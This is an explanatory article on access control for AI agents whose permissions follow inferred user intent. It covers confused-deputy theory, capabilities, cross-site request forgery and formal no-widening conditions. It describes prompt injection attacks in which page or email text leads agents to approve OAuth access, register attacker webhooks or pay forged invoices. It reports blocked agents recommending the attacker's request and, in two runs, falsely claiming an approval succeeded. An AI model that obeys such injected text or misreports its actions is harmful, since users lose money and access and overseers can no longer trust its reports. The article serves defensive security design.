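# Attacks on inferred user intent in AI agents whose permissions change with the task

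## What does it mean for an agent's permissions to follow the user's intent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing tool calls in a loop. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers the model, such as reading an email or sending a bank transfer. A tool call is a structured request that gives the tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on controlling such agents, describes the loop. A control program gives the model the user's request and the history of earlier calls. The model proposes the next call or declares the task complete. If it proposes a call, the program runs it, adds the result to the history, and starts the loop again.

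*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the tools available to an agent from the actions someone has authorised. A permission allows one particular operation, so an agent can be technically able to make many calls that it isn't permitted to make. Software called a reference monitor checks each proposed call against the current permissions and refuses any that they don't cover. In some agents, these permissions change with the task. The system decides what the agent may do based on intent signals, which are any evidence of what the user has authorised, such as a request, a click, a reply or a stored rule. This step is called intent inference, and an attacker who can influence it can obtain permissions without breaking the monitor.

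Agents read a lot of untrusted content, such as emails, web pages and shared documents, which someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written. A language model takes in this content alongside the user's request and sometimes treats a sentence in it as an instruction. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by putting instructions where the agent will read them, which requires no password or access to the user's machine.

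### Why one fixed set of permissions fails

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. For a program with one job, an engineer can list those permissions in advance. A general-purpose agent does many jobs, which need different permissions. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. The agent needs it when a user asks to refund the person who paid them last week, but when a user asks for a summary of the inbox, any use of the tool is theft. A fixed policy must either permit transfers, which allows theft during the summary task, or forbid them, which prevents the refund.

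According to *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), current systems give an agent either full access or none. To have an agent create one calendar event, the user has to give it access to the whole calendar, including permission to change existing entries. If the user then asks it to find time for a meeting, the agent can delete another meeting to make room.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, measured the trade-off between usefulness and security on 20 file and email tasks. An agent with no restrictions completed 14 of them on average. Under a fixed policy that forbade every change to files or mail, it completed none. Under one that forbade only deletion, it completed 12.2, but the policy did not stop inappropriate actions, such as forwarding emails about security flaws because a message in the inbox requested it. This failure is stronger evidence than the zero, which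 partly reflects the choice of tasks, since every task required the agent to write something.

Companies usually assign permissions to human staff by role, so an accountant has the same permissions whatever the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of setting permissions for each task to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work, and says companies settled for roles because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute a set of permissions when the work begins. Roles also suit agents badly. Databricks, a data-platform company, gives the example of an agent whose role allows it both to read a table and to grant others access to it. A role-based check permits both actions, even when the task only requires reading.

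*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) states the goal formally. In slightly simplified notation, the permissions for a task t are the set

Π(t) = {(s, x) : s ∈ T(t), x ∈ X(t, s)}

where T(t) contains the tools that the task needs and X(t, s) the operations it needs on tool s, such as reading or writing. The grant begins with the task and ends with it. All the difficulty sits inside T and X. Something has to compute them for a sentence that the user has just typed, and the sentence may not settle the answer. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that could prepare a report from the user's records locally or send the records to an outside service for processing. Both plans finish the job, and only one of them discloses the records.

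### From purposes in databases to intent in agents

Database researchers had reached the same point two decades earlier through work on privacy. A privacy policy usually specifies what data may be used for, regardless of who uses it. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021) gives the example of a system that may release health data for a patient's treatment but withhold it from drug research. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun, Bertino and Li (2004) extended earlier "Hippocratic" databases, which stored permitted purposes alongside the data. They attached intended purposes to the data and an access purpose to each query. The database answers only if the access purpose falls under the allowed purposes and under none of the prohibited ones.

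Byun and colleagues considered three ways to determine the purpose of a database query. Users could state it, each application could be registered with a purpose, or the system could infer it from context. For example, an employee in the shipping department who opens a customer's address in a particular application during business hours is presumably shipping something. They called determining the purpose crucial because the access decision follows directly from it. In their own system, users state the purpose, though they conceded that this requires complete trust in the users.

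Earlier work used the name "intent-based access control" for systems that share little else with today's agent systems. Almehmadi (2015), in *On the potential of intent-based access control (IBAC) in preventing insider threats*, used it for a system that reads brain signals to catch authorised employees who mean harm, and reported 100% accuracy in detecting intent among 30 participants. In *DePLOI* (2024), an "intent" is a database access rule written in ordinary language, which software turns into formal grants.

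Agent researchers took up the idea in 2025. Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed Conseca, which writes a new policy for each request, and Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change while the task runs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, argued for a separate reasoning engine that would weigh the task's intent together with identity, setting and norms, because the model doing the task is too easily manipulated to police itself. Vendors followed, with Databricks describing a form of authorisation that ties a session to a declared purpose and checks every action against it. Hingnikar and Aguiar, who both work at the identity company Okta, present intent-based authorisation in their talk *From Scopes To Intent* as a way to limit an agent's access dynamically, but one of their slides reads "Intent-inference IS NOT a solved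 problem".

### Where the inference happens

Systems differ in when they infer intent, and the timing largely determines which text can sway the result.

Conseca translates the user's request into permissions once, before the task starts. Its policy generator, a language model that writes the permission rules for one task, reads the request, the tool documentation, and any context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as email addresses and file names. For each tool, it outputs whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and a reason in plain English. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the rules let the agent send mail only as the user, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and they forbid deletion. Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules. Sapien's generator reads only the request and the tool documentation,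 and outputs a description of the permitted sequences of calls. At this stage, neither generator reads the body of an email or a web page, so a stranger has very little opportunity to influence the permissions. But when a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, nobody can write precise permissions before opening the email.

Progent infers a first policy from the user's request and repeats the inference as the task proceeds. After a tool call, a model reads the previous policy and the tool's output, then writes a new policy. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user wants the agent to do the items on a to-do list that arrived by email, and the first policy permits only the search for that email. The list requires a summary of recent mail and a post to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes permissions for those tools. This is a widening,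 because the agent may now make calls that it could not make before. A step later the agent finds the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name, which is a narrowing. A hostile email in the same inbox can also contain a request for more permissions, and that request reaches the model through the same channel as the legitimate one.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a permission reviewer decides whether the user has authorised each action the agent proposes. The reviewer is a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then blocks or allows the action. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's own commentary from the reviewer's input, so the reviewer does not see the text of web pages the agent reads, although the tool calls it sees come from a model that has read them. Auto mode is now the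 default on four of Anthropic's plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

### An invoice to pay

A user might ask an agent to read a supplier's email and pay the invoice if it matches the order. The order is stored in the user's purchasing system and records the goods and the agreed price. The email comes from outside. The agent has tools to read mail, look up orders and send payments.

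The request clearly justifies a permission to pay, but the amount and account number appear only in the email, which is untrusted content. A policy generator that works before the task starts can therefore permit a payment but cannot fill in its two most important arguments. It can only tie them to something the agent will read later. For the similar request "Pay my Acme invoice", Tiffany and colleagues show a policy that makes the agent read the invoice list first, takes the vendor's name from the request, and rejects an amount that does not come from the invoice data. The supplier's invoice allows a better check on the amount, since the order contains a price that the sender of the email did not write. The account number cannot be checked this way because the order does not record where the money should go. An invoice can therefore match the order in every respect and still contain an attacker's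 account number.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes that each field of a permission have exactly one source that may fill it. The user supplies destinations and approvals, while documents and tool results supply only data. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue (a kind of report) in a named code repository. Text from the PDFs may go into the issue, but it may never determine which repository receives the issue.

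Applied strictly, this rule blocks the genuine invoice as well as the forged one, because an account number is a destination and the user named a supplier but no account. The payment could go ahead if the account number came from a source the user had already approved, such as a stored supplier record.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish context that settles a choice within the user's grant from context that would enlarge the grant. A trusted directory may identify a recipient whom the grant already covers. A document that proposes an extra recipient would enlarge the grant, which requires approval from someone with the authority to enlarge it. The account number in the email appears only to identify the supplier's account, but if someone has forged it, it effectively adds a recipient.

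### Capturing the agent and capturing the inference

The agent chooses actions, and the intent inference decides which actions the system will allow. An attacker can aim at either.

Suppose a prompt injection in the supplier's email takes control of the agent, which then proposes to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The monitor finds no permission for forwarding mail and blocks the call, so the attacker gains little from controlling the agent's reasoning. Now suppose the attacker's text instead reaches the step that infers what the user wants, and the resulting policy permits forwarding mail. The agent proposes the same call, and the monitor, correctly enforcing that policy, allows the inbox to be forwarded.

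Let U be the calls that the user has actually authorised, P the calls that the inferred policy permits, and E the calls that the system executes. Perfect enforcement guarantees E ⊆ P. The user needs E ⊆ U, which enforcement guarantees only if P ⊆ U. The monitor cannot establish P ⊆ U because it has access only to P. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat expressing the user's authorisation correctly and preserving it during execution as separate obligations. Sharma and Grossman limit AC4A's guarantees to correct enforcement of the permissions it receives and assume that those permissions are right. Tiffany and colleagues write that "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all". Their security tests give the attacker complete control of the agent but assume that the model writes the initial policy faithfully.

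The inference can also fail when nobody attacks it. The blog post *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t* describes a system in which a model turns the user's message and address book into a list of permitted operations, and a database lookup blocks everything else. Its developers tested two settings with the same enforcement on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the material an agent reads. When the model granted only what the user had explicitly asked for, all 240 injection attempts failed, but the agent finished only 33.3% of the tasks without human approval. When the model also granted what the request seemed to imply, that share rose to 65.8%, but three attacks succeeded. Each used a permission broad enough to cover the attacker's goal, such as permission to send email to anybody.

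A forged invoice can exploit the same kind of slack. If the policy permits one payment but does not specify the account number, the attacker does not need to compromise the agent or the inference of the user's intent. An agent that follows the user's request exactly will use the user's authority to pay the account in the email, which the attacker chose. Security researchers have called a program in this position a confused deputy since 1988.

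## What is a confused deputy, and where does one appear in an agent?

The original confused deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), telling what he called "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a SYSX file called STAT. To let it write to STAT, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX. That directory also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL.

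A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Tymshare gave the compiler its authority to write in SYSX, but the customer designated the file. Customers were allowed to run the compiler and choose an output file. Every access check passed because it examined the compiler, which was allowed to write in SYSX. Nothing checked whether the customer who chose BILL as the output file had any right to change it.

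Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A check for BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added one. The code that wrote the debugging output became wrong only when Tymshare granted the licence, and finding the problem would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

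Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and could not specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program do so. If the compiler then tried to open BILL with the customer's authority, the request would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had to protect things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

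### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". On Unix, for example, a program that opens a file supplies the file's name but no credentials. The operating system allows or refuses the request based on the program's permissions. A program with permission to open a file can therefore do so just by naming it, even if someone else chose the name.

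Most systems store permissions in access control lists, which record the users who may read or change each file. A program refers to the file some other way, usually by name, and anyone can pass along a name without passing along any permission. Miller and colleagues argue that confusion is likely when a program receives names and permissions separately and later combines them.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold a capability to STAT and use it to write the statistics. The customer would hand over a capability to the output file instead of typing a name. A customer with no capability to BILL could not hand one over, so the compiler would not need to inspect file names.

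Miller and colleagues distinguish two properties that this solution combines. If a system has no ambient authority, a program must select the authority it uses, so it can keep the permission for statistics apart from the permission for debugging output. The program can then avoid confusion, but a careless one could still try every permission it holds until one works. If the system also has no designation without authority, nobody can name an object for the program without supplying the right to use it. This prevents the attack on BILL even if the compiler's author never thought about security.

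An agent with a payment tool and the user's bank login has ambient authority over the user's money, so the tool will pay any account number the agent passes to it. A capability-based version of the tool would accept only payee references, each of which already carried the right to pay that payee. It would reject an account number copied from a supplier's email.

### The web's confused deputy

Web browsers have ambient authority too. When a user signs in to a website, the site stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that identifies the user's session. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to that site, including requests that another site caused. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) describes the resulting attack. The user visits a malicious page, which makes the browser send a request to an honest site, which treats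 the request as the user's own.

Gmail had this vulnerability in late 2007. A malicious page could make a visitor's browser send Gmail a request that Gmail accepted as part of the visitor's session. Barth and colleagues recount that an attacker used the vulnerability to add a filter forwarding David Airey's email, then took control of his web domain. They also note that Airey later repudiated the incident.

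Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* explains that the browser is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts for the user and also follows the instructions of the pages it displays. At Tymshare the attacker was the person running the compiler, whereas in cross-site request forgery the person running the browser is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who supplies something for the browser to read. Attacks on agents usually follow this second pattern.

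Sites most commonly defend themselves by putting an unguessable value in each of their own forms and rejecting any request that lacks it. Waterken describes this as a move from ambient to explicit authority. An attacker can still name the action but doesn't have the value that the request must also contain. The same page applies this remedy to clickjacking, in which an attacker disguises a sensitive button so that the user clicks it unknowingly.

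Another defence uses provenance, a record of where a request came from. Browsers can include the address of the page that caused a request, and the receiving site can reject requests from pages it doesn't trust. Barth and colleagues used advertisements that ran in 283,945 browsers to test how often that address reaches the site. Networks often removed it from unencrypted requests for privacy reasons, but rarely from encrypted ones. Barth and colleagues proposed a new header that would identify only the originating site. In *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues (2013) went further by having browsers withhold ambient authority from requests to participating sites unless an approved site had caused them.

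### The agent as deputy in a signed-in browser

A browser agent reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms, often in a browser where the user is signed in. Its requests carry the user's authority regardless of what led the agent to send them. A secret value in the site's form doesn't stop a misled agent, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it with the secret included.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) measured how easily text on a page could direct that authority, using two actions that give an outsider lasting access to a user's account. In the consent scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export and authorises nothing else. A consent screen is open at another site, where an outside application is requesting access to the user's account through OAuth, a standard for granting such access without sharing a password. In the webhook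 scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide includes an attacker's URL for a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends an account's events. Once the agent registers the URL, the service will send billing events to the attacker.

For the attack runs, Hossen added a two-sentence note to the page the agent had to read. The note described the approval or registration as ordinary work and contained no instruction to ignore the agent's task. The agents used browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic or GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. A local server simulated every site and recorded each request, so the results do not depend on what the agents reported.

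All 73 attacks without a defence succeeded. The table shows in how many finished runs the agent completed the approval or registration. Hossen tested the written instruction only with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the consent scenario.

| Type of run | No defence | Written instruction | Check at the service |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack, consent | 53 of 53 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 53 |
| Attack, webhook | 20 of 20 | Not tested | 0 of 17 |
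| Same task, benign note | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 73 |
| Task that names the action | 19 of 19 | 9 of 10 | 73 of 73 |

In the 92 benign runs without the written instruction, no agent sent a request to approve or register anything, which shows that the agents did not do so by habit. The comparison is weaker for the consent scenario than for the webhook one, because the benign consent page also lacked the link to the consent screen. The benign setup guide kept its link to the settings page, and no agent registered a URL in those 20 runs.

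The consent screen gave a careful reader some warning, because it displayed a permission code containing the word "privileged". One version also included an instruction to review the details before approving. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in all ten attack runs on that version.

Under the model's written instruction, only the user's task could authorize an approval, and page text could not extend that authority. This is the right policy, but seven of ten attacks still succeeded. On another version of the pages, where labels marked the injected note as untrusted and the consent screen used standard OAuth wording, one of ten attacks succeeded under the same instruction. The size of the difference is uncertain because each version had only ten runs, and several features of the pages changed together. But a developer who had tested only the labelled pages would have greatly overestimated how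 well the instruction worked.

The perfect success rate comes from tests of two models, with one direct, visible note per scenario. In further tests on the labelled pages without the instruction, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, approved access in four of ten runs. When Hossen made the note less direct and moved it into small print, GPT-5.4 approved access in none of ten runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 approved it in four of ten.

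### Checking the request where it takes effect

Hossen then moved the policy out of the model's instructions and into the service that receives the request. Each task has what he calls an authority envelope, a list of the actions the task authorises. An entry for a consent request identifies the application, the account and the extent of the access, while an entry for a webhook identifies the URL. The service fixes the envelope before the agent starts and rejects any request that does not match it. A summary task has an empty envelope, so the service rejects every approval.

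The agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, so the check did not make them harder to fool, but the service rejected the request each time. Many agents tried again, for a total of 103 requests. When the task named the action, the service accepted the request in all 73 runs, so the check was not simply refusing every request.

A further test shows why the envelope must be specific. The task authorised access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected every one. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs. An envelope that named only the application would have allowed Claude's approvals.

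Most of the difficulty now is in writing the envelope, a problem Hossen's experiment largely avoids. In some runs he wrote the authorised action into the test configuration. In the others, ordinary code extracted it from the user's request by matching two fixed sentence patterns, one for each kind of authorised task. Any other request produced an empty envelope. Neither method used page content or a language model, so an attacker who controlled only a page could not influence the envelope. He acknowledges that software for interpreting free-form requests would be a separate component with its own errors. The 70 rejections are therefore strong evidence about enforcing a correct envelope, but almost none about inferring one.

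In the webhook task, the service's strict check would reject a legitimate address in the guide as readily as a malicious one, because the user did not name a URL. The user would have to repeat the request with the URL included. The check also works only if the service can identify sessions driven by an agent and receives the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot write to. It protects only the services that use it, and the test version did not compare the extent of the requested access with the user's task. Hossen notes that a real envelope would have to include the extent of access, since the outside application chooses how much to request.

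The attacker could still influence the user after the request was blocked. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent attacks, the agent's final answer recommended approving the access request as a next step. A user who followed that advice would approve the request themselves. In two other runs, the answer wrongly stated that the approval had gone through.

### The intent inference as deputy

The component that decides what the agent may do can also be seen as a confused deputy. A policy generator or permission reviewer has the power to grant permissions, which comes from the user or operator. If untrusted content influences what it grants, an outsider is directing that power. This use of the term extends Hardy's, since he wrote only about a program acting on files. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead lists the confused deputy and injected text that leads an agent to acquire wider permissions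 as separate threats.

To test the extension, we can look for the features of the Tymshare case in Progent, described earlier, where a model may rewrite the agent's permissions after reading a tool result. Suppose a stranger's email names a recipient and the model adds that recipient to the policy. The user granted the power to widen the policy, but the stranger, who could not have changed it directly, chose the new recipient. If nothing checks whether the stranger was entitled to make that choice, all the features are present. The harm can also outlast a single confused action, because the monitor will correctly allow every later message that the new permission covers.

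The test excludes grants that are too broad but that no outsider influenced, such as the earlier example of permission to email anybody. Keeping untrusted content away from the model would not prevent those mistakes. If a malicious email later leads the agent to use such a permission, the confused deputy is the agent, not the step that inferred the permission.

A harder case arises when the attacker influences a decision without naming anything. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities do not prevent all confused-deputy attacks. They first defined what it means for a program to be free of them. For every location that the attacker wants to change, at least one of two conditions must hold:

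- The final value is the same whatever the attacker does.
- The attacker could have written that final value there directly.

The attack on BILL violates both conditions, and capabilities stop it because the attacker has to supply a reference to the file. But a trusted program might already hold the right to write to a protected location, and write 41 there if a setting the attacker controls is on and 42 if it is off. The attacker then decides which of the two values the program writes, without supplying a reference, though they cannot choose any other value. Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation.

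A permission reviewer that answers "allow" or "block" can also be a confused deputy, because it already has the power to allow and an attacker only needs to influence its answer. *ToolFence* (2026) illustrates how a design can remove explicit designation but leave some implicit influence. When the agent needs a capability outside its original permissions, a judge model decides whether to grant it. The judge sees the user's request and a description of the capability, but not the concrete values in the proposed call. For a payment, the description can require that the recipient come from the user, but it omits the account number the agent wants to pay, so an attacker can't use the call to show the judge an account number. But the agent's proposal triggers the review, and something the agent read may have led it to make that proposal.

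Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking as a remedy. The system labels each value with the least trusted party that contributed to it and refuses to write the value to any location that party could not change. A simple version tracks only copied values, so it misses the choice between 41 and 42. A full version also labels decisions, and Rajani and colleagues proved that it prevents every attack covered by their definition.

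Full tracking is very restrictive for a language model because any part of its output may depend on any part of its input. A policy the model wrote after reading a stranger's email would carry the stranger's label throughout, so the system would have to reject the legitimate to-do list along with the malicious request. Rajani and colleagues met a mild version of this problem in the compiler, where customers legitimately influence their own bills because a longer program may cost more to compile. Their solution is endorsement, which lets the programmer mark code that deliberately acts on outside influence and exempt it from the rule. An invoice needs similar treatment, because a supplier should affect the amount of a payment without controlling where it goes. A compiler's programmer can decide once which influence to allow, but an agent system has to decide for each task.

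*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should consult two records at each tool call, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where the content that motivated the call came from. An inbox appears in both because the agent needs authority to read it, and because it contains text that should have no authority over what the agent does next.

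### Where the comparison with the compiler fails

Hardy's compiler used the customer's file name only as the destination for debugging output it was always going to write, so no choice of name could have made it do a different job. Hossen's webhook scenario closely resembles this, since the user asked for setup work and the page supplied only the URL. In the consent scenario, however, the user asked for a summary, which requires no approval, and the page supplied the action, its object, and a reason for taking it.

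This difference changes what a repair can achieve. The compiler's programmers knew which write was for statistics and which was for debugging, and capabilities let them express that knowledge in the program. With an agent, the intention itself is in doubt. *Silent Egress* (2026) contrasts traditional cases, where it is unclear which party the deputy serves, with agent cases, where it is unclear what that party intended.

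*AIRGuard* (2026) uses the term "authority confusion" for cases where an agent treats attacker-influenced content as sufficient justification for an action. For example, an email address can be valid and appear in a relevant document but belong to someone the user never meant to contact. Checking that the agent copied the address correctly would not reveal this.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that language models are "inherently confusable". He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, so they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. He recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes information from some party,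 its privileges should drop to that party's. In the invoice task, this rule would prevent theft, but it would also block legitimate payments, because a supplier has no right to spend the customer's money.

Hossen's results support the concern about models, but they also show that a confused model need not compromise the whole system. The agents remained confused in every gated attack run, but the service still rejected their requests. An intent inference that reads untrusted content lacks this protection unless something outside the inference limits the permissions it can grant.

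Researchers also disagree about how widely to use the term. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases in which the user lacks a permission that the agent has. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salary and receives it because the agent can read the personnel database. A system can prevent this by checking the employee's own permissions. The same check would have allowed every approval in Hossen's experiment, where users were granting access to their own accounts, as they may, and the page's author was the one who lacked authority. A developer who adopts the narrow definition may therefore fix the salary problem but leave the user's session open to attack.

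### What capabilities leave undecided

Capabilities make a grant precise and prevent anyone from forging it, but they do not determine which grants a request should receive. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under capability control, states that capabilities determine whether a program may request an operation on a resource, but "they do not determine whether that operation falls within the current task". The design therefore keeps a separate record of what the task allows.

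In the invoice task, if the system has no stored supplier record, some component still has to choose which account to pay. A policy generator that takes the account number from the email could create a valid capability to pay the attacker, and the payment system would accept it.

In a conventional program, the programmer makes such choices when writing the code. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent has no such programmer, because its tasks arrive while it is running. Their system, IntentCap, assembles each capability from the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. A language model proposes the capability, and a checker written in ordinary code accepts it only if it is no broader than what the user authorised. When they merged all four sources into one trusted context in tests, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events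 it should have denied. With the sources kept separate, it accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from existing benchmarks.

IntentCap derives the user's maximum authority from structured fields, such as selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals, and its threat model assumes that an attacker cannot alter them. These fields largely settle what the agent may do when a user selects two PDFs and names a repository, but a request like "sort out my invoices" leaves almost all of them empty. Zheng and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on capability generation to future work.

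## What must be true for a permission to widen safely?

IntentCap's checker accepts a new capability only if it is no broader than what the user authorised. The same rule can apply to any system that infers permissions. Let u be the user's request, c the untrusted content the system has read, and G(u, c) the set of tool calls the system then permits. Each member of G is a call with its arguments filled in, so paying €4,200 to one account and paying €4,200 to another are different members. The baseline, G(u, ∅), is the set the system would permit if it had read no untrusted content. Trusted records, such as the user's purchase orders, stay fixed, so the notation omits them.

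One possible requirement is that untrusted content never changes the permissions:

G(u, c) = G(u, ∅) for every c

Security researchers call this kind of requirement noninterference. They usually apply it to secrets, meaning that sensitive data may not affect public data. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, consider that too strong in practice, because real systems release some sensitive information as part of their intended function. It is also too strong for many agents, because a system that satisfied it could not withdraw permission to pay after reading that the supplier had cancelled the order.

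A weaker requirement, which we can call the no-widening condition, lets untrusted content remove calls but never add them:

G(u, c) ⊆ G(u, ∅) for every c

An attacker who controls c may still make the system withdraw every permission and so make the task fail, but cannot make it permit a call it would otherwise have refused. If the baseline G(u, ∅) lies within U, the set of calls the user has authorised, then G(u, c) ⊆ G(u, ∅) ⊆ U whatever the attacker writes. The developer has to get the permissions right for the case where nobody attacks, but does not have to anticipate every attack. Myers and colleagues draw the same conclusion about releasing secrets. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* states it as a rule in its 2023 account of robust declassification: any violation an attacker can cause must already exist when the attacker does nothing.

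Obstruction can still do harm. An attacker might stop an agent from sending a fraud warning or paying a bill before its deadline. They can also steer the agent by removing options. If the user's request permits a booking at either of two hotels, a false review could make the system rule out one, leaving only the other. The attacker has then chosen the hotel without gaining any authority, since the user authorised both bookings.

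A developer can enforce the no-widening condition without trusting the inference. The system computes the baseline before it reads any untrusted content, stores it, and afterwards permits only calls that are in both the baseline and the latest inferred set. Even if an email corrupts a later inference, the permitted calls stay within the baseline. The system has to store the baseline rather than recompute it because a language model may answer the same request differently each time.

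The condition allows permissions to grow when the user makes a new request, since that changes u. It rules out growth that only the untrusted content can explain. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a similar rule, called Authority Non-Escalation. Like Zhou and Zhang, it distinguishes settling a choice within the user's grant from enlarging the grant. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may identify the file. In terms of G, the search result selects a call from the baseline, which must therefore cover every file that might be the report.

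### An invoice for €4,200

In the invoice task, suppose the order is for €4,200 and the user's supplier record lists account A. Before opening the email, the system can permit payments to A up to the price of the order:

G(u, ∅) = {pay(x, A) : 0 < x ≤ 4,200}

The range allows for a smaller invoice, such as one sent after a partial delivery. The table compares three ways of setting the permissions once the email arrives. One copies the amount and account from the email, one satisfies noninterference, and one satisfies only the no-widening condition. The last could permit any subset of the baseline. In this example, it narrows the permission to the invoiced amount and withdraws it if the email conflicts with the order or the supplier record.

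| Email asks for | Copied from email | Noninterference | No widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,200 to A | €4,200 to A | Up to €4,200 to A | €4,200 to A |
| €3,900 to A | €3,900 to A | Up to €4,200 to A | €3,900 to A |
| €4,200 to B | €4,200 to B | Up to €4,200 to A | Nothing |
| €6,000 to A | €6,000 to A | Up to €4,200 to A | Nothing |

If B is a thief's account, only the system that copies from the email permits the theft. Under noninterference, a misled agent could still overpay the supplier by €300 when the invoice is for €3,900. The no-widening system prevents the overpayment, but anyone who can send a convincing forgery can delay the payment.

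Suppose the email naming B is genuine because the supplier has changed banks. The permissions are the same as before. The no-widening system therefore blocks a legitimate payment, and the noninterference system still permits payment only to the old account. The user could call the supplier on a number they already have and then update the supplier record. The baseline would then contain B because a trusted record had changed.

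A new supplier has no stored account, so the baseline contains no payment and both conditions block every invoice from that supplier, genuine or forged. Permitting a payment of €4,200 to any account would satisfy both conditions but allow the theft, because the baseline would already contain the payment to B.

*ToolFence* handles a similar payment by letting the user choose the source of the account details. The user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill file, and the permission requires the recipient to come from that file. The monitor blocks the payment if another message proposes the same amount for a different account, but a forged bill would pass the check.

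### Deciding what to trust

Both conditions resemble rules that Ken Biba proposed for military computers in the 1970s. Biba assigned an integrity level to each program and piece of data, indicating how much others can rely on it. Under his strict rule, a program may not read anything below its own level. An agent design follows this rule if the model that plans actions never reads untrusted content. Such a design also provides noninterference.

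Biba's low-water-mark rule lets a program read anything, but lowers its level to match the least trustworthy thing it has read:

new level = min(current level, level of the data read)

The program may modify only objects at or below its current level, so reading can shrink the set of things it may change but never enlarge it. This is another form of the no-widening condition. But the level never rises while the program runs, so in practice a program that reads one untrusted file may be unable to finish its job until someone restarts it.

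Useful systems therefore make deliberate exceptions. Endorsement, which in the earlier example let a supplier affect the amount of a payment, treats an untrusted value as trusted. Declassification is the corresponding exception for secrets and releases protected information. An attacker who can influence the decision to endorse or declassify can use a permitted exception to get around the rule. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the requirement that attackers have no control over whether a system releases information or what it releases.

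*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) gives an example that closely matches an attack on intent inference. A service holds new data under an embargo and releases it if the time of the request is later than the embargo. But the requester supplies that time, so they can get the data early by giving a false one. The comparison works correctly, but the requester controls which policy the service enforces. To let requesters choose a time in the past, the service can first check that the time is in the past and only then endorse it. The requester still influences the result but can't get the data early.

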